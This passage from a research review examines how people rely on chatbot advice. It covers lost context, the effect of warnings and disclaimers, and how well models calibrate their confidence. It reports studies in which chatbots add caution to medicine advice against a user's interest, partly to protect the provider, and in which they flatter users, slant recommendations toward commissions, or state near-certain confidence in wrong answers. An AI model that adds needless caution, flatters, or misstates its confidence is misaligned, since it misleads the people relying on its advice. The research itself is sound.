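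The second problem was that participants could barely pick out the models' better suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct. One participant explained a choice by saying that the AI had seemed confident.

The same thing could easily happen with a message to a partner. Suppose someone asks for a reply to "Fine, do what you want" and forgets to mention that it is their anniversary. The chatbot drafts a cheerful thank-you. The writing is fine, and the reply would probably pass any test that gave the chatbot only those five words.

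Tests without real users are a poor guide to how well a chatbot advises people. In some of Bean and colleagues' scenarios, a model scored above 80% on medical exam questions about the relevant conditions, but fewer than 20% of the people using it gave correct answers. Using LLMs to play the patients didn't solve this, because the simulated patients did better than real people and their results hardly predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult.

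The trial also differs from ordinary life. Participants only read about symptoms, while someone with a real headache can answer follow-up questions that a written scenario doesn't cover. They also earned £2.25 and faced no danger if they chose badly. Even perfect communication with the models would have had limited value, because the models alone chose the right course of action only slightly more than half the time.

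### What caution costs

Making advice more cautious to improve safety has drawbacks. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured some of them in real patients. In June and early July 2025, a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, sent randomly chosen patients a link to a chatbot when they booked an appointment online. The chatbot used a general-purpose LLM adapted for health questions. Patients used it before 17% of the visits for which they had the link.

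The chatbot attached a caution to 70% of its mentions of general medicines, 88% of its mentions of antibiotics and 91% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine. But when it mentioned diagnostic tests, it recommended them without reservation 94.5% of the time. Patients hadn't usually raised either subject. They mentioned general medicines in 11% of their messages, while the chatbot mentioned them in 59% of its replies.

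This tilt carried over into what the doctors did. Across 11,666 visits, offering the chatbot lowered the share that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from about 87%, and raised the share that included a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from about 23%. Most patients ignored the link, so the estimated effect on those who used the chatbot is much larger. For every 100 of their visits, an estimated 27 fewer ended in a prescription and 16 more included a test. The changes were concentrated among doctors who said they were open to what patients had learned elsewhere.

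It isn't clear whether the patients were better off. Doctors in China often overprescribe, so fewer prescriptions may be an improvement, and the researchers found no sign of harm in the following two weeks. But some patients may have missed a medicine they needed or had an unnecessary test. Those with access to the chatbot also reported lower satisfaction and less intention to follow their doctor's advice, though only 13% of patients answered the survey.

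Chen and colleagues attribute the tilt to legal risk. A company could be sued over a medicine that its chatbot recommended, but an unnecessary test costs the company nothing. They point to OpenAI's published guidelines, which listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as an aim of model behaviour. Concern for users' safety probably also explains some of the tilt, since taking the wrong medicine without a doctor can injure someone and a blood test rarely does.

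The researchers also put the patients' opening messages to six other models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All of them recommended tests far more freely than medicines. However, the share of medicine mentions that were recommendations without a caution ranged from 10% to 56%. The medical evidence is the same for every developer, so differences that large suggest that design choices matter too. (Some of the range comes from wording: GPT-4o often wrote that a doctor might prescribe something, which the researchers counted as a recommendation.)

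Some chatbots answer questions about a mole, a contract clause or a marriage by suggesting that the user see a professional. That answer is hard to fault, but following it every time would mean fees, waiting and a fair amount of worry, and someone who gets the same suggestion about everything may ignore it when it matters.

### Whether newer models are better

Most of these results come from models that their providers have since replaced. Bean and colleagues call their results a lower bound and expect newer models to do better on medical tests, but they doubt this will automatically help real users. A member of the team writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain.

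OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes what its researchers call the first independent safety evaluation of the product. They wrote 60 cases and varied the circumstances of each, producing 960 responses. The chatbot recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies, according to the abstract in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. It also sent about 65% of non-urgent cases to a doctor, Digital Health Insights (2026) reports.

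The chatbot was therefore not cautious enough about the dangerous cases and too cautious about the minor ones. Making it more cautious across the board would have fixed the first problem but worsened the second. Clinicians wrote the cases, so users were not to blame for the errors. In one case, the chatbot described signs of early respiratory failure but advised waiting. The tests were designed to be difficult, so the 52% isn't the share of ordinary conversations that go wrong.

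Newer models aren't consistently better at personal advice either. In the Reddit comparison, GPT-5 seemed slightly less sycophantic than GPT-4o, but the raters scored it slightly lower on nearly everything else, including warmth and likely effectiveness. GPT-5 may have given worse advice, or people may mark an adviser down for being less pleasant. On caution, the hospital chatbot's answers resembled GPT-5.5's more than any other model's in the comparison, so its tilt isn't limited to older systems.

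A newer model could plausibly reduce the loss of context by asking more questions before it answers. Stopping people from choosing the wrong suggestion out of several would be harder, because their choice depends on how the model presents the suggestions as well as on its knowledge. Only trials with real users can show whether a given model achieves either.

### Money, and who profits from the answer

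The health trials, the sycophancy study and the Reddit comparison did not test financial advice, and their results apply to it only in part. Some questions about money should be easier than medical ones, because banks and governments publish fees, interest rates and tax rules. The main risk with these questions is that the AI's answer is out of date.

Other money questions depend on context that the user may not think to give. Suppose someone asks which fund to put £2,000 in and doesn't mention that they owe £2,000 on a credit card at 25% interest. The debt costs them about £500 a year, and very few funds would reliably earn that much. Even if a chatbot compares the funds accurately, its advice is poor because it should have asked about debts first. Advice on the phone contract goes wrong in the same way if the customer forgets to mention spending two months a year abroad.

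Bad financial advice can also go unnoticed for years. Chen and colleagues group it with medicine and car repair as a credence good, meaning a service whose quality the customer can't easily verify. A fund's returns don't reliably show whether buying it was sensible or reckless, so the customer can't tell an honest recommendation from one that serves the adviser.

Advertising and commissions give a provider a reason to slant its chatbot's advice. A labelled advert beside an answer may not affect the answer. A commission on sales is more worrying, because the provider can earn more by changing the recommendation. For example, the best phone contract for a customer might cost £15 a month, while another costs £18 and earns the chatbot's provider £40 for each new customer. If the chatbot recommends the £18 contract, accurately praises its coverage and leaves out the cheaper one, the customer pays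 £72 too much over two years. A test that counted false statements would find none, so detecting the bias would require comparing many recommendations with the best deals available at the time.

Removing adverts and commissions wouldn't remove every commercial motive. In the sycophancy experiments, people were 13% more willing to return to a chatbot that had backed them, so a company funded by subscriptions also has a reason to tell customers what they want to hear. And if legal risk does explain the hospital chatbot's tendency to recommend tests, a provider's interests can shape advice even when nobody has paid for placement.

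Biases like these are harder for users to catch than ordinary mistakes. Asking a chatbot the same question twice will expose some random errors, because the answers may differ, but it does little to reveal a bias towards commissions, because both answers will probably share it.

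## Do general warnings make people rely on AI more wisely?

On the evidence so far, general warnings mostly don't make people rely on AI more wisely. The UK trial by Luettgau and colleagues can't settle the question, because every participant received the same caution. Other researchers have compared people who see a warning with people who don't. They have found that warnings can lower trust in an AI or weaken its influence, but they have seldom found that warnings help people tell its good advice from its bad.

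### How researchers measure reliance

Researchers usually have people answer each question twice. A participant answers alone, sees the AI's advice and then answers again. If the first answer already matches the advice, the person has nothing to decide, so researchers set those cases aside and study the disagreements. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, sort the disagreements into four outcomes:

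| | Person follows the AI | Person keeps their own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Advice would improve the answer | Positive LLM reliance (PL) | Negative self-reliance (NS) |
| Advice would not improve the answer | Negative LLM reliance (NL) | Positive self-reliance (PS) |

Negative LLM reliance is overreliance, and negative self-reliance is underreliance. Counting the cases of each kind gives three measures:

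- Relative LLM reliance (RLR) = PL / (PL + NS), the share of good advice that people follow.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = PS / (PS + NL), the share of bad advice that people reject.
- Appropriate reliance ratio (ARR) = RLR / (1 − RSR), the share of good advice that people follow divided by the share of bad advice that they follow.

An ARR of 1 means that people follow good and bad advice equally often, so they are no better than chance at choosing when to listen. An ARR above 1 means that they show some judgement, following good advice more often than bad.

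When the answer is a number, people can also move part of the way towards the advice. Weight of advice (WoA) measures how far they move:

WoA = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose a customer thinks they use 20 gigabytes of data a month, a chatbot estimates 40, and the customer settles on 25. The customer has moved 5 gigabytes of the 20-gigabyte gap between the two estimates, so the weight of advice is 5/20, or 0.25. Ignoring the chatbot would give 0, and adopting its figure would give 1.

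### Why distrust alone doesn't help

Suppose someone disagrees with an AI 100 times about questions that have right answers. The AI is right in 70 cases, the person in 20, and neither in 10. Without a warning, the person follows the AI 80% of the time, whether or not it is right. They get 56 right answers by following good advice (80% of 70) and 4 by keeping their own correct answers (20% of 20), for a total of 60.

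If a warning makes them follow the AI only 60% of the time, whether or not it is right, they keep 8 of their own correct answers instead of 4 but get only 42 from the AI instead of 56, so their total falls from 60 to 50. If a different warning leaves them following 80% of the good advice but only 40% of the bad, they get 56 right answers from the AI and 12 from themselves, for a total of 68.

| | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | ARR | Right answers |
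|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 80% | 80% | 1 | 60 |
| Warning that lowers trust | 60% | 60% | 1 | 50 |
| Warning that improves discrimination | 80% | 40% | 2 | 68 |

With the first warning, the person follows bad advice in 18 cases instead of 24 but ends up with ten fewer right answers. Researchers who measured only overreliance would count that as a success. To help in a case like this, a warning must improve discrimination, the ability to tell good advice from bad.

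Even the second warning leaves the person slightly worse off than following the AI every time, which would give 70 right answers. If they still follow 80% of the good advice, they must follow less than 30% of the bad advice to get more than 70 right. The more accurate the AI is compared with the person, the better the person must be at telling good advice from bad to improve on always following the AI.

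If the person were instead right in 70 of the disagreements and the AI in 20, uniformly cutting reliance from 80% to 60% would raise the number of right answers from 30 to 40. A warning that only makes people warier can therefore do some good where they are right more often than the AI, as they may be about their own partner, but it does harm where the AI is right more often, as it may be about early cancellation fees.

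The ratio can also mislead because it doesn't show how often people follow the AI. Someone who follows 10% of the good advice and 5% of the bad does discriminate between them, and has an ARR of 2, the same as in the last row of the table. But they get only 26 right answers because they reject most of the good advice.

Real participants can also lose accuracy by overriding AI advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested different ways of presenting AI advice that was right in 75% of trials. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and incorrect advice in 9.7%, so an override was more than twice as likely to add an error as to remove one. They still did better than overriding at random, which would have rejected correct advice three times as often as incorrect advice. The different presentations changed how often people followed correct advice, but had no detectable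 effect on how often they caught the AI's mistakes.

### A disclaimer that worked on one task

Bo and colleagues recruited 400 US adults online. Each answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for US law schools, and estimated from photographs how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. Participants answered before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o, and could earn a small bonus for correct answers both times. The researchers arranged for half of the advice on the logic questions to be wrong.

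One group saw the AI's advice unchanged. A second group also saw a disclaimer asking them to "verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem" because the AI "may not have complete information about your context". A third saw the advice with highlights on words to which the model had given a low probability. The fourth saw the AI's reasoning without its final answer and had to work out the recommendation.

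On the logic questions, the groups scored as follows:

| Advice | RLR | RSR | ARR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.66 | 0.44 | 1.17 |
| With disclaimer | 0.71 | 0.56 | 1.62 |
| With highlighting | 0.52 | 0.62 | 1.35 |
| Without the final answer | 0.58 | 0.63 | 1.54 |

People who saw the unaltered advice followed 66% of it when it was good and 56% when it was bad, so they barely distinguished between the two. With the disclaimer, people followed 71% of the good advice and 44% of the bad. The other two changes also made people reject more bad advice, but people seemed to reject more good advice too. Only the disclaimer produced a statistically significant improvement in the ratio.

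This is the best evidence for a simple disclaimer, but it is fragile. Of twelve comparisons of the ratio across the two tasks, this was the only one to reach statistical significance, and it only just did (p = 0.04). With that many comparisons, one such result could easily be luck. The disclaimer group also didn't get significantly more answers right. Across all four groups, participants got 36.0% of the logic questions right alone and 46.1% after seeing the advice. If they had always picked the better of their own answer and the advice, they would have got 62.1%.

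With the disclaimer, people gave the AI's estimates for the jars less weight, but their ratio did not reliably improve. This was true whether the researchers counted any movement towards the advice as reliance, only moves of more than half the distance, or only near-total adoption. On the strictest definition, the disclaimer raised the share of bad advice that people rejected from 68% to 79%. The share of good advice they rejected also seemed to rise, from 53% to 61%, though that difference could be chance. This resembles the warning in the worked example that lowers trust in good and bad advice alike.

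Bo and colleagues point out that the advice about the jars was longer and more detailed, which may have led some people to adopt it as a shortcut and others to ignore it. Another possible reason is that people could act on the disclaimer in only one of the tasks. They could reread a logic question and test the AI's argument against it, but they couldn't count beans hidden in the photograph. The researchers had also asked them not to consult other sources, so they could do little to "verify" the advice except think again. Many everyday questions are easier to check than either task. If a warning prompts a customer to check what a chatbot says about a cancellation fee, they can look in the contract.

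People's confidence was a poor guide to how well they had decided. On the logic questions, confidence rose more after people had wrongly followed or wrongly ignored the AI than after they had made the right choice, which gave them little reason to look for their mistakes. The disclaimer helped a little on these questions, because people who saw it gained less confidence from following bad advice than good advice. On the jars, only the group that had to work out the AI's answer reliably gained more confidence from good decisions than from bad ones.

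### Other warnings about mistakes

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested ChatGPT's real notice, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." They gave 186 medical students three cases that each fitted two diagnoses, then showed them an explanation, supposedly from ChatGPT, of why the diagnosis they had rejected was correct. The notice made almost no difference to how often students changed their diagnosis (15.9% of the time with it and 15.3% without).

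The title overstates the finding, though. The students relied little on ChatGPT to begin with (their average weight of advice was 0.15), so a warning could not reduce that reliance much. The results are also compatible with the warning having roughly halved the odds of changing a diagnosis or more than doubled them. Because the researchers had made every case ambiguous, neither changing a diagnosis nor keeping it was clearly a mistake. People who readily follow a chatbot on personal matters might respond differently to a warning.

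The notice is also meant to get people to check, which is different from getting them to trust less. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts experiments by whether they measured scepticism, checking or reliance, and lists both this study and the one by Bo and colleagues under reliance alone. A notice that led people to consult a second source could be useful even if it left their trust unchanged, but these experiments couldn't detect that.

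An older experiment had a more encouraging result. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 people 18 questions with answers from GPT-3.5. Six answers were true, six contained a subtle invention and six an obvious one. One of the obvious inventions described something white as neon green and called it a closely guarded secret of space agencies. Half the participants also saw a notice that the answers might contain inaccurate information. They rated the false answers as less accurate than the other participants did, but did not rate the true answers lower.

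This means participants got better at telling true answers from false ones, which is what a warning should achieve. But the effect was small, and two-thirds of the answers were false, far more than a chatbot user would normally expect. Participants also rated the answers instead of acting on them, and being wrong had no consequences for them. Someone who wants to know by tonight whether leftover rice is safe to eat may be less inclined to look for faults in a convenient answer.

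Longer or more forceful warnings have not reliably worked better. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave some pupils in their last years of secondary school a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it. The pupils solved maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Pupils adopted the wrong suggestions 52.1% of the time. The text did not significantly reduce how often they did so, and it made them ignore more of the correct suggestions, according to the University of Warwick's summary.

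Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau tried to make people distrust an AI that was helping them classify images and whose advice got worse over time. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, an article from their research centre, TRR 318, reports that calls for scepticism did not improve people's performance and tended to make it worse.

General warnings often fail to help people tell right answers from wrong ones, because the same notice appears with both. They can help only indirectly, by prompting people to use knowledge or sources they already have. People who have neither can only trust every answer a little less.

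### Trust and influence can part ways

Many warnings aim to protect people from an AI that leans one way, such as towards agreeing with them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed it to treat the user's behaviour as justified. One group saw no label. The others saw a banner above the chat throughout, with one of three messages:

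- The chatbot is AI, not human.
- The chatbot is AI and "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- The same warning about agreement, followed by a statement that this has been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The first banner had no detectable effect. The other two made people trust the chatbot slightly less, see it as less objective and feel less inclined to use it again. But people remained about as convinced that they had behaved well, and were no more willing to apologise or make amends. They also felt just as understood by the chatbot. The researchers suggest that its influence may work through such feelings, which a factual warning does not change. They also suggest that people accept that flattery sways others but doubt that it sways them.

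The paper's title overstates the contrast between trust and influence. Trust fell by only 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. The two stronger labels also lowered people's belief that they were right by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09, which could be chance but is not far below the smaller falls in trust. The team had decided beforehand that an effect under 0.15 would be too small to matter, and their results for this belief don't rule out effects of up to 0.19 or 0.20. So the labels may have had a small benefit that the experiment couldn't confirm, but a large benefit is very unlikely.

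*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) found nearly the opposite pattern. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed political questions, such as whether to allow denser housing, with an LLM instructed to change their minds. Some participants first read a warning that LLMs can make honest mistakes, and that people can also prompt them to persuade or manipulate by presenting one side of an issue. The warning reduced the change in participants' attitudes by about 48%, but did not significantly lower their general trust in AI.

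The warning halved a change that was already modest, and its estimated effect was about two points on a 100-point scale. In the second experiment, also telling some participants which way the LLM would argue made no detectable difference. The work has not yet been peer reviewed. It also doesn't show that people became more discerning, because most of the questions had reasonable arguments on both sides. The warning may reduce the influence of good points as much as misleading ones, a possibility Orchinik and Rand leave for future research.

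Still, a warning worked here but had little effect on flattery, most likely because of the direction of the advice. Most of the political participants faced an LLM that argued against their existing view, so the warning gave them a reason to resist, which they already wanted to do. Someone who has just heard that they were right to snap at their partner has no such wish. If so, warnings about personal advice would help people dismiss a chatbot that challenges them but not one that flatters them, which would be unfortunate. Neither experiment tested this directly, and they differ in other ways too.

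The way a chatbot writes may matter more than the warning beside it. *Empowering Calibrated (Dis-)Trust in Conversational Agents* (Metzger and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment in which information about a chatbot's possible errors did not change people's trust in it. An authoritative style raised their trust, and people who trusted the chatbot more were more persuaded by it. If the same holds for commercial chatbots, the confident tone of an answer could undo a caution printed under it.

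General information about AI also seems to have little effect. Guidi, Reina and colleagues (2025), in *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI*, gave 280 Italians a text about the history of AI, a text about its technical abilities or a recipe for tiramisu. The choice of text hardly affected how much they trusted AI in the scenarios that followed. The subject of the scenario mattered more, and trust was lowest for personal relationships.

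Overall trust may also be the wrong thing to measure. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 UK adults to judge the output of an AI that assesses photographs of skin lesions. They told one group that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's assessment. This warning reliably affected calibration when people rated individual cases, but not when they rated the system as a whole. Even for individual cases, calibration depended more on which cases people saw than on what the researchers had told them.

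General warnings may be more useful before people ask a question than after they get an answer. Ayre, Taba and colleagues, in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, tested a short animation and a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions. The 592 participants were Australian adults without a university education. Those who saw either the animation or the images were less willing to ask ChatGPT about higher-risk health problems, but just as willing to ask about lower-risk ones. People can make this distinction between questions without being able to spot a wrong answer. However, the trial measured only what they intended to do.

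### What happens when people see the same warning every day

People stop noticing a warning they see constantly, an effect psychologists call habituation. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of a browser extension that shows warnings about AI risks during chats, notes that people pay less attention to repeated computer security warnings over time and follow them less often. Bo and colleagues raise the same worry about their own disclaimer and suggest that it might work best for new users or for a chatbot that people use only occasionally.

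Getting used to a warning and ignoring it is partly sensible. Suppose someone asks a chatbot five questions a day, every answer carries a notice, and one answer in ten is bad. They will see the notice 1,825 times in a year, and about 1,640 of those answers will be fine. If the chatbot improves so that only one answer in a hundred is bad, the notice will be a false alarm 99% of the time. A better AI therefore gives people more reason to ignore its warning, even when the answer is one of the few bad ones.

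Few experiments can detect whether people stop noticing warnings over time. Participants in the study by Bo and colleagues saw the disclaimer four times, and the medical students saw the ChatGPT notice with three cases. Many had probably seen similar notices before, but a new message in an unfamiliar experiment attracts more attention than a grey line at the bottom of an app. The small benefits that researchers measure in a single session may well be larger than the benefits after months of use. *Safety Nudges* calls for longer trials to find out whether warnings keep people's attention once they are no longer new.

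Providers could show warnings only when something about the answer or the question calls for one. These warnings would not be general, and their value would depend on whether the provider could tell when to show them.

### Whether a disclaimer can raise trust

A disclaimer could also backfire. People tend to think well of an adviser who admits to not knowing everything, so they might read "this may be inaccurate" as a sign of honesty and trust the rest of the answer more. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) reports some comments of this kind. One participant wrote that the disclaimer increased their confidence because it made the AI seem aware of its limitations.

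The study is weak evidence for the idea. Its 52 participants gave 378 sets of ratings of short paragraphs about finance, health or AI. When Todkar asked how much the disclaimer had influenced their opinion, they gave average scores of 3.23 to 3.40 out of 5 for paragraphs with a disclaimer, depending on its position and format, and 3.12 for paragraphs without one. Because people reported nearly as much influence when there was no disclaimer, we can learn very little from their answers about a disclaimer's effect. The disclaimer on the AI paragraphs also described them as general information about AI systems, so participants were not judging a chatbot's answer to their own question.

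The larger experiments don't support the idea either, at least on average. Trust fell slightly under the stronger labels that Ibrahim and colleagues tested, and it did not change significantly in the studies by Orchinik and Rand or by Metzger and colleagues. Some people may still take a disclaimer as a mark of honesty while others take it as a warning, and an average would hide both reactions. A more common risk is probably that people see the notice, feel they know about the problem, and carry on as before.

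### Choices without a right answer

Most of this research uses questions with right answers. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) likewise notes that earlier studies of overreliance mainly used multiple-choice questions. The formulas for RLR and RSR require right answers, because researchers must first decide which advice was good.

For some personal choices, researchers could come close to defining a right answer. Bo and colleagues suggest that their measures could extend to tasks such as planning a trip, where a plan either meets the traveller's requirements or doesn't. Similarly, if a phone customer needs 30 gigabytes a month, coverage at home and no more than a one-year commitment, the cheapest contract that meets these requirements is a reasonable "right answer". The measure would fail only if the customer had listed the wrong requirements, which people often do.

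Bo and colleagues count following advice that doesn't improve the answer as overreliance, which causes a problem for matters of taste. Suppose someone would be equally happy with pasta or curry, leans towards pasta and switches when a chatbot suggests curry. They have lost nothing, but the switch would count as overreliance. Weight of advice avoids this problem because it measures only how far people move towards the advice, but that also means it can't show whether they should have moved.

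The method also assumes that people have an answer of their own before they see the AI's. Someone who asks a chatbot how to reply to a hurtful message may not have drafted anything, so researchers would have no first answer to compare. Making people write one would change their behavior, because answering first encourages them to think. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected their results, and they expect that many people won't answer first in ordinary life.

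Because there were no right answers, Ibrahim and colleagues asked people whether they had behaved well and whether they should apologise, make amends or change. This approach treats less certainty and more willingness to apologise as improvements. But as in the earlier sycophancy experiments, some participants may have been right not to apologise, and a warning that led them to apologise would have made things worse.

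## Do specific statements of uncertainty work better?

Specific statements of uncertainty can work better than general warnings, but only if they appear on the answers most likely to be wrong and the person has a better way to decide. People respond to phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", but models don't reliably attach them to the answers that need them.

### What a specific disclosure can say

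A specific disclosure can state how sure the model is, what it doesn't know about the user, what the answer rests on and what would change it. Suppose someone asks a chatbot which of four phone contracts to take. With a general warning, they get a recommendation followed by "AI can make mistakes." A specific disclosure might read:

"I'm fairly sure contract B is the cheapest of the four for 30 gigabytes a month, but I don't know how good its signal is at your home. The prices come from the networks' websites on 3 March. If you spend more than a month a year abroad, contract C would probably cost less."

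The specific warning prompts the customer to check a coverage map and think about their holidays, while the general one leaves them to guess what to check.

Zhou and colleagues tested cards with general warnings about health risks on 500 people. The cards lowered trust in LLMs but did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on one. Participants who knew less about AI tended to lose more trust, and they did not become more confident in that decision either.

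Most of the experiments below test only the first kind of statement, how sure the model is.

### "I'm not sure, but"

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 US adults answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most of the team worked at Microsoft, and the AI answers came from its Copilot in Bing chatbot. Half of those answers were wrong. For two groups, half of the AI answers opened with a phrase expressing uncertainty. One group saw first-person phrases, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and the other saw impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". A third group saw the answers without these phrases, and a fourth had no AI. All four groups could search the web.

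| | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges reliably lowered agreement with the AI and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges seemed to do the same, but those differences could be chance. The two hedged groups did not differ reliably from each other on either measure, so these results don't show that first-person wording is better. Within the groups, impersonal hedges seemed to lower agreement more. Agreement was 84.7% for answers without an impersonal hedge and 70.9% for answers with one. The equivalent drop for first-person hedges, from 79.5% to 73.4%, could be chance.

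The researchers placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than others. The hedges could still help by making people rely less on the AI, which was right only half the time, while people without it got about three-quarters of the questions right.

The same hedges could make people less accurate if the AI were usually right. When the AI was right, people answered correctly 92.2% of the time without a first-person hedge and 89.2% with one. When it was wrong, the hedge raised their accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%. If those rates held for an AI that was right 90% of the time, a randomly placed first-person hedge would lower accuracy from about 87% to 85%, and an impersonal one from about 89% to 80%. These estimates are rough because people might treat a more reliable AI differently, but they show why the placement of hedges matters more than their wording.

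First-person hedges also made people less inclined to use the system (2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 without hedges). A provider whose chatbot hedges honestly may therefore lose customers to one whose chatbot doesn't.

### What people read into an answer

Models often contain better information about their reliability than their answers convey. A model assigns a probability to the answer it picks, which researchers can read out as its internal confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared this probability with how likely people thought the answer was to be right after reading the model's text. The 301 participants saw questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

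One measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60 and generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

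In one version of the experiment, people trusted long explanations (a median of 115 words) more than short ones (a median of 34). But the long explanations made them no better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." Chatbots tend to explain at length, which could therefore offset some of the effect of an opening statement of uncertainty.

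The researchers then worked out what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence, with "I am not sure" on low-confidence answers, "I am somewhat sure" on medium-confidence ones and "I am sure" on high-confidence ones. People's estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, though. They could see which of the model's answers were less reliable, but most lacked the knowledge to find better ones. When they overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model would have been right 39% of the time. Participants in the Copilot experiment could search the web, which may explain why hedges helped them. A customer who reads "I'm not sure about the cancellation fee" can check the contract, but someone who reads "I'm not sure how your partner will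 take this" may have nothing to check, although they could wait or ask the partner.

### What calibration requires

Suppose three chatbots each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. The first says it is 90% sure every time, so it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. The second says it is 70% sure every time. The third says it is 90% sure of 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 40% sure of the other 40, of which 16 are right.

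The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |average confidence − accuracy|

| | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Always 90% sure | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Always 70% sure | 0 | 0.50 |
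| 90% or 40% sure | 0 | 0.79 |

(The AUC here counts ties as half.)

The second and third chatbots are both perfectly calibrated, but only the third helps a user decide what to check. Someone who checks its 40 doubtful answers will find 24 of the 30 errors. With either of the others, they would have to pick 40 answers at random and would find about 12, because saying "I'm about 70% sure" every time gives no more guidance on what to check than a general warning.

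### How well current models manage it

Recent tests have given mixed results on how well models' stated confidence matches their accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average but was right about 82% of the time. It gave almost all of its answers a confidence between 90% and 100%, which did little to distinguish good answers from bad. Claude Fable 5's stated confidence varied more and nearly matched its accuracy in the easier condition.

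*The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) found a similar problem in many models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1. Their stated confidence averaged 99–100%, but their accuracy was between 56% and 72%. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception, with accuracy and average confidence both at 83.8%.

Models did better in other tests. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), GPT-5 at its standard setting had a calibration error of 0.067 and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 0.069, close to the 0.053 of the one person who took the test. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports errors of 0.12 to 0.13 on logic proofs for the three best-calibrated models. One was Gemini 3.1, whose confidence was nearly useless in the test with DeepSeek.

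Calibration therefore depends on the model, the task and how researchers ask the question. Good calibration on logic proofs is weak evidence of good calibration on phone contracts, and none of these figures comes from everyday advice. Researchers also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, which most users never do. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that models use few hedges in ordinary text and use them inconsistently. The models were also less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious. If current chatbots do the same, people will get less information about uncertainty when they are more worried.

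*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) offers a partial explanation of why models' stated confidence can be so poor when their internal confidence is fairly good. The researchers traced inflated confidence to a small set of model components that respond to the model's answer largely regardless of whether it is correct. Adjusting ten components improved calibration considerably, so the problem may be fixable.

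Calibration makes sense only for answers that can turn out right or wrong. No test can establish that a chatbot is right 80% of the time about whether an apology is warm enough. For such questions, the other kinds of specific disclosure are more promising. "I have only heard your side" requires no estimate of probability, and it identifies the missing information that makes advice on quarrels unreliable.

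### Showing people the model's own estimates

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) ran the closest follow-up to the Copilot experiment, but used a model's own estimates of uncertainty instead of random hedges. Their 192 US participants, all with degrees, answered eight medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which was again right half the time. One group saw a single uncertainty score for each answer, a second saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, and a third saw the answer with uncertain words highlighted. A control group saw none of these.

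None of the displays improved accuracy. It was highest in the control group, at 65.7%, and as low as 61.7% with the displays, though the differences could be due to chance. Highlighting words made people agree with the AI more often (73.0%, compared with 67.4% in the control group). The diagram made people check less. They clicked a link for 31.8% of questions instead of 55.7%, and they also searched the web less.

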